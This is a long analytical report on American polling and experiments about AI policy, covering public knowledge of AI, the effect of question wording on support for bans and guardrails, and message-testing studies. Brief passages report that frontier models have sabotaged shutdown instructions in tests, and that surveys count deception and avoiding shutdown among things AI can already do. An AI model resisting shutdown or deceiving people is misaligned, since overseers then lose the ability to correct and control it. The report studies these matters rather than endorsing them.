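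The same survey shows that people can know a fact without knowing the experts' word for it. Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is "hallucinating", but 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive. Some people agree with almost any statement, which could have inflated the 74%. But 68% also correctly disagreed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up, so that can't be the whole explanation. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

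As with "hallucination", people who can't define "alignment" might still understand "making sure an AI system does what its developers intend". If so, proposals that use the word have a naming problem, which is easier to fix than a gap in knowledge.

### Whether AI reasons worse than people

Some questions that look like tests of knowledge have no agreed answer. For example, YouGov (2026) polled 1,604 adult citizens for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June 2026 and asked how AI's thinking and reasoning compare with those of humans. It found that 43% said AI was worse, 21% about the same and 17% better. Adults under 45 were less likely to say worse (38%) than older adults (47%).

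By then the strongest models could outperform most people on many reasoning problems, so "worse" described frontier models poorly. But the question didn't specify which AI, and "worse" could have been a fair judgement of a free chatbot that had just made a silly mistake. The question also didn't specify the kind of reasoning, which makes a large difference. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 44% said AI was better than humans at questions that require factual knowledge, and only 18% said it was worse.

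Opinions about how well AI performs particular tasks are changing slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares responses from 3,270 US adults interviewed in May 2026 with results from 2023. The share saying AI performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their view moved to "about as well" rather than "better".

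This matters for proposals about superintelligence, which concern systems far more capable than today's. A voter who believes that AI reasons worse than people may fully understand such a proposal and still consider it premature.

### Self-rated and tested knowledge

Most Americans say they know something about AI, but the share depends heavily on the choices pollsters offer. In the same Gallup survey, 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March 2026 how much people felt they knew, only 45% chose "a great deal" or "a good amount", down from 47% in April 2025. Self-rated knowledge therefore moved in opposite directions in the two series.

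Researchers often rely on self-ratings because they are cheap and need no answer key. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors, counted 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge of AI. Of these, 66 used self-ratings and only 10 tested that knowledge.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a survey for the Future of Life Institute in which respondents said which of 16 things AI could already do. Many knew that it could recommend films and could not feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew that it could deceive humans, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. The pollsters put 24% of people in a high-knowledge group (12 or more right), 61% in a moderate group (8 to 11) and 15% in a low group.

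Many people could reach the moderate group by guessing. Someone who tossed a coin between "already can" and "not yet" for every item would average eight right, and about 56% of such guessers would score moderate, 40% low and 4% high. The public did better than this, mainly because many more people scored high, but a moderate score is weak evidence of what any one respondent knows.

Self-ratings in this survey were a poor guide to scores. Most high scorers claimed only basic (45%) or working (35%) knowledge. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge held views closer to those of low scorers. Of these self-described experts, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 39% of low scorers. This doesn't prove that the self-described experts were overconfident. Some of them must be experts, since 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning also supported unrestricted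 development.

Research on genetically modified food has found overconfidence among its opponents. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested a representative US sample on general science and genetics, and asked people how well they understood genetically modified food. People with more extreme opposition scored lower on the test but rated their own understanding higher. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and when they asked about gene therapy, but not when they asked about climate change.

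If the AI survey is a guide, people who overrate their knowledge of AI are more likely to favour fast development than to oppose it. In the debate over engineered food, it was sometimes safe to assume that the technology's defenders were well informed and its critics confused. Campaigners for AI safety can't assume the same about their opponents and supporters. The climate result is another reason not to expect one pattern for every technology.

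### Labels for food that contains DNA

Engineered food also provides the best-known case of people backing a proposal they don't seem to understand. In January 2015 Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist then at Oklahoma State University, included a question about DNA labels in a monthly survey of about 1,000 US consumers. About 80% supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which is nearly all food, and 82% supported them on genetically engineered food.

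Brandon McFadden and Lusk followed this up in *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food, and how that affects beliefs* (2016), and again found nearly equal support for the two labels. About a third of respondents thought ordinary tomatoes contain no genes, so careless answers to an odd question do not explain all of the support for a DNA label.

People asked whether food "containing DNA" should be labeled may take the phrase to mean added or altered DNA, since they reasonably assume that a pollster has a reason to propose the label. Others support almost any label because information seems harmless. The result is better evidence that 80% support for a label can mean very little than that 80% of people think DNA is dangerous.

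Polls on AI can have the same problem. If most people support "mandatory audits of frontier models", some of them may simply like audits and would support them even where they aren't needed. A pollster could check by including a pointless AI rule among the real ones and comparing how much support each gets.

### A percentage, a phrase and a greenhouse gas

A vaccine that is "95% effective" prevents 95% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred, but the phrase is easy to misread as meaning that 5% of vaccinated people will fall ill. In the main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, 8 vaccinated people developed the disease, compared with 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, a reduction of about 95%. If 5% of vaccinated people had fallen ill, there would have been 900 cases in a group of 18,000.

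People often misread a percentage when nobody explains what it is a percentage of. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast meant. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like these. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. The "six weeks" of Anthropic's training delay can also mislead people if nobody explains what it refers to.

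The phrase "shared clinical decision-making" can mislead people even though it contains no numbers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it for vaccines that it doesn't recommend by default to everyone in a group, leaving the choice to patients and clinicians. A parent could easily think it describes any conversation with a doctor and not realize that the vaccine is no longer recommended by default. Asking parents whether they like to share decisions with their doctor would not reveal this mistake, since nearly everyone who made it could still say yes.

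A 2019 BVA poll for the nuclear fuel company Orano found that 69% of French adults thought nuclear power contributed to climate change. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, which emit no carbon dioxide as they generate it. Mining uranium and building plants do cause some emissions, so respondents who meant "a little" were not strictly wrong, and Orano had an interest in publicising the mistake. Even so, such a high figure suggests that many people assume a technology they associate with danger and pollution must also be bad for the climate.

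### Why a wrong answer may not affect an opinion

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 71% of high scorers and 45% of low scorers thought that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, or should be developed only once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. This difference can't establish that teaching people about AI would make them more cautious.

High scorers were also older and better educated, and cautious respondents were older too, so age could account for part of the gap. The test itself may account for more, because it counted "already can" as the right answer on the items about deceiving humans and avoiding shutdown. People who feared AI would tend to get those right without knowing the evidence.

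McFadden and Lusk came closer to showing that knowledge affects opinion. After answering factual questions about genetically engineered food, their respondents rated their own knowledge somewhat lower and the food slightly safer. But they may have rated the food safer because the questions hinted at what the researchers believed. Experiments that compare people who were taught the science with people who were not are a better test.

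Correcting a false belief can change a person's mind only if that belief is one of their reasons. Suppose two opponents of nuclear power both say in a survey that reactors emit carbon dioxide. The one who opposes it because of radioactive waste can learn that reactors emit none and remain just as opposed, while the one who opposes it because of climate change might reconsider.

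## Opinion polls on AI proposals and the effect of question wording

Pollsters often ask whether people support AI proposals but have rarely tested whether people understand them. In late 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast and wanted the government to control it more tightly. But support for any particular measure depended heavily on the alternative the pollster offered.

### Opinion in late 2026

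Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults from a panel that NORC recruits at random. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

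Other polls from 2026 had similar results. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in a May YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 71% said AI was moving too fast. In February, 63% chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), even though Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Fewer people thought the pace was about right (19%) or too slow (2%) in Pew's poll than in AP-NORC's, so people without a firm opinion may tend to choose those answers when they can't say "not sure", though the two polls were seven months apart.

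Polls show more division over what to do about the pace of AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

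In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% of Americans wanted AI slowed or stopped, but 70% did not choose to stop it, so campaigners on opposing sides could both cite the poll accurately. The "stop" option included its condition, so people who preferred slowing down could see that the stop would be temporary.

### One ban, two alternatives

The clearest evidence on how the alternative affects support for a ban comes from a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that conducts research and polling on AI. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it questioned 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people volunteer to join. Many of its questions were forced choices, in which respondents picked between two stated policies or said they were not sure. Three of these questions compared the same three policies, two at a time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of each policy:

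- No regulation: producers of AI models would face no additional rules, and users would be responsible for any illegal activity.
- Regulatory guardrails: companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- Ban: building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved that they would be safe.

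Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists all 1,007 respondents under each of the three questions, so the same people answered every version, although a note on methods in the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) suggests that different people did. The note mentions "split-sample experiments", which show different versions of a question to different random groups. Because the same people answered, the change did not come from differences between groups, and at least 42% of respondents (63 minus 21) chose the ban in one question but not in the other.

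At least 29% of the sample chose both a ban over no regulation and guardrails over a ban, because the shares giving each answer, 63% and 66%, add up to 129%. Those two answers are consistent for someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least. This is not equivalency framing, because the two questions offered different choices.

When a poll asks every respondent every version of a question, earlier questions can affect later answers. If respondents saw the questions in the printed order, they had already answered more than a dozen about AI policy, several of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and had just compared guardrails with no regulation. A split-sample experiment, in which each respondent sees only one version, would avoid this problem.

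The choice of alternative affected support for the ban more among college graduates than among other voters. In both groups, 63% chose the ban over no regulation. When the alternative was guardrails, support for the ban fell to 13% among graduates and 25% among other voters. Graduates may have read the long descriptions more closely, or they may have had more faith in regulation.

The survey also shows how easily a conditional pause can be confused with a ban. The option's text described a temporary prohibition, but its label was "Ban". The institute called it "an outright ban" in its charts, though it explained in the accompanying report that the prohibition was temporary. Some respondents may have noticed only the label. The institute could test this by giving half of a new sample the same text under the label "Pause".

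### The alternative people have in mind

Many polls ask whether people support a measure without naming an alternative, so respondents have to imagine one. Suppose that a share *q* of the public imagines no regulation and everyone else imagines mandatory guardrails. If each group then answered as the institute's respondents did, support for the ban would be:

63*q* + 21(1 − *q*) per cent

Support for the ban would reach 50% only if about 69% of people thought the alternative was no regulation at all.

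Results from several surveys fit this explanation. All the measures in the table would stop some kind of AI development until a safety condition is met.

| Measure | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they can control it (AI Policy Institute) | None stated; agree or disagree | 82% |
| Immediate pause until safety is proven (Bryson Gillette) | None; people rated each approach separately | Just under two-thirds |
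| Ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Slowing down, and two other options | 30% |
| Ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |

The surveys differ in their samples, dates and wording, so offering respondents an alternative cannot explain every gap between the results. But the figures of 82% and 21% come from the same respondents. At least 48% of them both agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it and chose guardrails over a ban.

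These answers are easy to reconcile. The guardrails were meant to stop AI from evading human control, so respondents could reasonably expect guardrails to provide the control they wanted. The ban would also take effect sooner, because it covered any AI more powerful than today's systems, not only AI smarter than humans. Still, citing the 82% as support for a ban overstates the result.

Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute comes closest to separating support for a permanent prohibition from support for a conditional one. In it, 64% of respondents thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or be developed only once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Thirty percent of the sample chose "never", which leaves about 34% who attached a condition. If a campaign's audience mistook a conditional prohibition for a permanent one,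 the campaign could lose about half of its potential supporters.

Support is even lower for banning AI that people already use. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,000 adults could pick more than one policy from a list. Only 17.7% picked a ban on the use of AI, while 39.9% picked taxing AI companies and data centres and distributing the money to all Americans.

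Legislators often choose between a bill and current law. Where current law requires little of AI companies, the 63% may be a reasonable guide to how voters would see a proposed ban. Once an opponent introduces a milder safety bill, the 21% becomes more relevant. Companies that want to defeat a ban can therefore back modest standards instead of defending deregulation, which hardly anyone supports. Campaigners for a ban would then have to persuade people that those standards would fail.

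### Local data centres

The AI Policy Institute found a smaller shift when it asked about data centres. When respondents chose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative to the ban was allowing data centres with AI guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the guardrails. The same 1,007 people answered both questions, and the ban was worded identically in each.

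The AI Policy Institute concluded in its press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) that opposition depends less on the data centres themselves than on whether they come with rules. This goes further than the evidence, because the guardrails offered covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and jobs, but not electricity, water or noise, and 38% of respondents still wanted no data centre.

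An independent poll also casts doubt on the conclusion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens conducted in June and July. Opposition to a local data centre had risen by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If a lack of AI regulation were the main reason people opposed data centres, both figures would probably have risen.

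The press release also exaggerates the popularity of regulated data centres. It describes "majority support" for them, but the figure is 47%. It adds that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one nearby, but the only alternative in that question was an unregulated data centre, so anyone who wanted neither had to answer "not sure". When respondents could choose to keep data centres out, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the regulated version.

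### Eight questions about oversight

The institute compared the results of eight questions to find out whether support for federal oversight persists when the wording changes. Support ranged from 59%, for letting government experts test advanced models for national security risks, to 78%, for having guardrails rather than no regulation. On every question, supporters of oversight outnumbered opponents by at least five to two.

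The eight questions, which the institute calls "framings", describe different policies, so the 19-point range isn't purely an effect of wording. Part of it comes from the alternatives respondents were offered. Only 8% chose no regulation over guardrails, whereas between 19% and 24% chose milder options such as voluntary review, light-touch oversight or standards led by companies. Few politicians would campaign for the no-regulation option as the institute described it, so the 78% is probably the least useful of the eight results for predicting a real political contest.

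Opposing arguments also seem to affect support. The institute asked whether people supported or opposed eight specific policies, and gave arguments for and against each. Three of these questions were also among its eight on oversight. Support averaged 65% and was lowest, at 55%, for shared international safety standards, where the opposing argument was that China could keep developing AI without restrictions. Agreement averaged 84% for the three agree-or-disagree statements about human control, which came with no opposing argument. The missing arguments can't explain the whole 19-point gap, because the statements also described broad goals and didn't mention an agency or cost. But a real bill will face opposing arguments, so the lower figures are a better guide to its likely support.

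### The guaranteed off switch

The most popular item in the survey was the single sentence "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Of those asked, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. It varied more by age, from 74% of voters under 35 to 94% of those aged 65 and over.

Agree-or-disagree questions tend to exaggerate support because some people agree with almost any statement, whether from politeness, haste or lack of interest. But this tendency can't explain most of the 86% agreement. The other respondents would be evenly split only if 72% of the sample agreed with everything. If a more plausible 15% did, about 84% of the others would still have agreed.

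The order of the questions may also have made respondents more likely to favor an off switch. In the printed questionnaire, the off-switch statement follows one asserting that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and another about not building AI smarter than humans until companies can control it.

The larger difficulty is that the statement doesn't specify what the switch would be. In its report, the AI Policy Institute acknowledges this and describes three layers of control that researchers discuss:

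- Upstream controls limit access to the specialised hardware needed to train and run frontier models. Examples are licensing and hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies proof of what it is and how it is set up.
- Midstream controls act on a model already in use. A developer might cut off customers' access to it, restrict what it can do, or make smaller corrections that stop short of a shutdown.
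- Downstream controls are the most familiar kind, and work by cutting a data centre's power, network connection or physical access.

These would be very different laws, but supporters of either could cite the same 86%. Developers can already cut off customers' access to models that run on the developers' own computers, so a law requiring them to keep that ability might change little. A licensing system for advanced chips would affect chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers, including many who have never trained a frontier model.

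None of the three layers clearly provides a guarantee. Cutting the power stops a model in a known data centre but not a copy running elsewhere. The institute's report notes that frontier models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests and that academic researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. A respondent who pictured a red button on a wall may have assumed the guarantee would be cheap and easy to provide.

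Even so, people who agree with the statement haven't misread it, because it sets out a goal and names no mechanism they could misunderstand. Lift passengers can reasonably insist on an emergency brake without knowing how one works. Wanting a way to shut down the most powerful AI systems is just as reasonable, and the difficulty of building one may be a reason to want it more.

If a legislature later passed an "AI Off Switch Act" that only required developers to be able to suspend customers' accounts, voters could wrongly believe that the act guaranteed a shutdown. The institute already overstates the result in its summary by claiming that voters want the most powerful systems built only if people can shut them down. The off-switch statement contains no such condition, although the statement about AI smarter than humans comes close.

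A better survey would describe a different layer to each of three random groups, along with its costs and who would control the switch. If support stayed near 86% in all three groups, legislators could treat the result as support for a policy. If support fell sharply for chip licensing, the original figure would still show that the goal was popular.

### Improvised answers and sponsors

People often have no ready opinion on a policy and form one from whatever the question brings to mind. The AI Policy Institute asked whether Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, a permanent basis in law. The question explained what the office does and why it could disappear, then gave both sides' arguments, and 64% were in favour. Few respondents are likely to have had a view on the office's legal status beforehand, so their answers show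 how voters respond to a balanced explanation, which most voters will never receive during a real debate.

A poll's sponsor can affect results through the questions it asks, the alternatives it offers and the findings it puts in headlines. The effect is easiest to see when rival sponsors poll on the same bill, as they did with California's Senate Bill 1047. The AI Policy Institute defends its methods by pointing out that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results closely matched. This is good evidence that its panels were sound, but YouGov used identical wording, so the comparison could not reveal any bias in the questions.

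The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, may also have influenced its respondents through the descriptions they read first. They read Bryson Gillette's description of superhuman AI, which mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and included the claim that many researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. Respondents then rated lists of benefits and risks. Nearly three-quarters went on to support slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. At least a third must have supported both, although development cannot both continue and stop. They were probably indicating which policies they could accept rather than which one they wanted most.

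The main reply to these criticisms is that majorities for regulation persist across wordings, parties and sponsors. Quinnipiac University, which does not campaign on AI, found 86% support for independent standards even though its question mentioned slower development as a drawback. In March 2026, 74% of its respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

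Concern about AI also varies fairly little with question wording. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. The AI Policy Institute asked a similar question that month with "totally neutral" as the middle answer, and found 56% concerned and 18% excited, twice Pew's figure for excitement. Pew's figure for concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since the summer of 2023, up from 38% in December 2022. Individual opinions may still have shifted in opposite directions and canceled out, but it seems unlikely that people were simply answering at random.

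The AI Policy Institute overstates its case when it describes the same majority across all age groups. Among voters under 35, 44% supported a formal safety review before release, with 35% opposed, and 46% supported mandatory safety testing, with 32% opposed. The institute questioned 215 people of that age, so the margin of error is about nine points and true support for either measure could be a small majority. Young voters still leaned towards regulation, but less decisively than older ones.

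### Whom people would trust with oversight

Most Americans do not want AI companies to supervise themselves. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In AI Policy Institute polling, 62% preferred government-led standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones.

Public distrust of companies does not necessarily mean trust in politicians. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job.

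This may explain an odd result in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 59% supported having government experts test advanced models, but 71% supported a bill requiring companies to run safety tests themselves. The gap was larger among Democrats (56% and 72%) than among Republicans (65% and 72%). The questions differed in other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect if some Democrats supported safety testing but did not want the Trump administration to do it.

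Bryson Gillette asked people who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among people who knew least about what AI can already do. Support for an AI safety law may therefore depend on who would enforce it, which people can't tell from a title such as "AI Safety Testing Act".

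## Experiments on AI messages and policy designs

A poll can show that worried people support regulation, but not whether worrying them more would increase that support. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different messages. Any difference between the groups' answers then comes from the messages or from chance.

Several experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested arguments about AI or broad features of AI regulation in this way. None compared a conditional proposal with its unconditional version. They can therefore show how much arguments change support for AI rules, but not whether leaving out a proposal's conditions changes it.

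### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction or something comparably permanent).

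The study used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling messages from a new set of four. Each person saw each message about three times.

The simplest way to score a message in MaxDiff is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times, with 400 picks as best and 150 as worst, would score +0.25. MaxDiff requires people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call every message compelling.

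Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Their best result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. People picked the other mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Better messages might similarly have improved the results for existential risk, although that theme did poorly across several styles of message.

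A MaxDiff survey ranks messages against each other, but it doesn't measure how much any of them changes support. Respondents pick one "best" and one "worst" in every question, so some theme has to come last even if all six would raise support. If the jobs messages would raise support for an AI law by six percentage points, existential risk could come last whether its messages would raise support by five points, have no effect or lower it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show each message to a separate random group, show no message to another group, and ask everyone about the same law.

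Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and their predictions about jobs may be unreliable. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates worried people slightly more but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

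### Changing a belief and changing a policy view

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) measured both kinds of change in an experiment with 2,142 Americans from an online panel. They were randomly assigned to read a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one, or nothing. The positive text said AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative text warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100. The table gives the average difference from the group that read nothing.

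| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Support was already fairly high, at about 42 among people who had read nothing, and many of them may have had other reasons for wanting regulation.

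The positive text had a much larger effect on support for the subsidy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this was because the text and the subsidy both concerned energy use in buildings. If so, information about a specific measure may change support for that measure more than general facts about AI do. For example, explaining what an audit clause does might affect support for an audited pause more than explaining how chatbots work.

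The experiment also produced evidence that people group different kinds of AI together. Participants who read about energy savings in buildings became eight points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although the two uses have little to do with each other. This makes it more plausible that some people could think a rule for frontier models covers every product called AI.

Half of the texts cited a scientist and half cited a news article, but the choice of source made almost no difference. However, the experiment measured opinions immediately after people read a single text, and in politics they would also hear replies and have time to forget what they read.

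### Petitions people say they will sign

The largest of the experiments on political messages about AI also checked whether the effects lasted. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants were first asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or by replicating how the human brain works. Only 24% of the control group chose prediction, the correct answer, despite being offered a small payment for getting it right.

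With three options, random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The low score suggests that many people held a mistaken belief instead of having no idea. But knowing little about AI did not significantly change how people responded to the messages that followed.

Those messages were statements by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and they could go back and reread it. But only 58.7% made no mistakes, and voters who hear a politician's speech once are unlikely to do better.

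In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how the statements changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

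The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign a petition for it. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, so Battiston and colleagues go too far in concluding that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Fatigue from the extra reading and questions could have made people less willing to sign, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the group with the pessimistic statement had the same extra work.

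All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. So people who want the government to "do something" about AI may not have a particular measure in mind.

Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Respondents had to follow a link at the end of the survey to sign, and many probably closed the page instead. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to statements, so they could not tell whether any statement affected how many people signed.

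The researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy views. In between, the United States held a presidential election and the German government collapsed, but the effect of a single message would probably have worn off anyway.

The message that changes the most minds may not produce the most action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI chatbots to try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. The chatbots persuaded some people to sign real petitions or donate money, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour.

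### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to existential-risk messages even if they work. They argue that attention to hypothetical catastrophes takes attention and resources away from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, for example, considers talk of existential threats a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar* discusses their position in a reply.

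*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this argument in three experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants came from an online panel, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Randomly assigned groups read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third rated all three.

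On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not significant after a correction for multiple testing.

One result favoured the critics, though it fell just short of significance after the correction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third experiment had more participants and found no such drop. Together, the results are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, at least in the short term.

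The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions. Respondents rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, but a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risk to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether existential risk displaces other subjects from political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

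Alarming messages about AI may also reduce people's confidence in safety testing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 people before and after they read articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. A campaign that used such articles to promote mandatory safety tests could weaken people's faith in those tests. However, the study compared one small group before and after reading, and the questions differed each time, which may account for some of the change.

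In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles about AI. Some versions described AI systems in human terms, saying, for example, that they "think", while others described the same systems as mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its language, although repeated exposure could still have an effect.

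### Testing the features of a policy

A conjoint experiment tests policies rather than arguments. Respondents compare proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

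Each proposal had three features. It aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote technological innovation, its rules came from either governments or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose between the two proposals in each of nine pairs, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They also rated every proposal from 1 to 7.

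The main result is a marginal mean, which is how often respondents chose proposals with a given feature, averaged over the other features. The invented example below has five choices and leaves out the national or international feature.

| Choice | Proposal chosen | Proposal rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, governments | Innovation, firms |
| 2 | Safety, firms | Innovation, governments |
| 3 | Innovation, governments | Safety, firms |
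| 4 | Safety, governments | Safety, firms |
| 5 | Innovation, firms | Innovation, governments |

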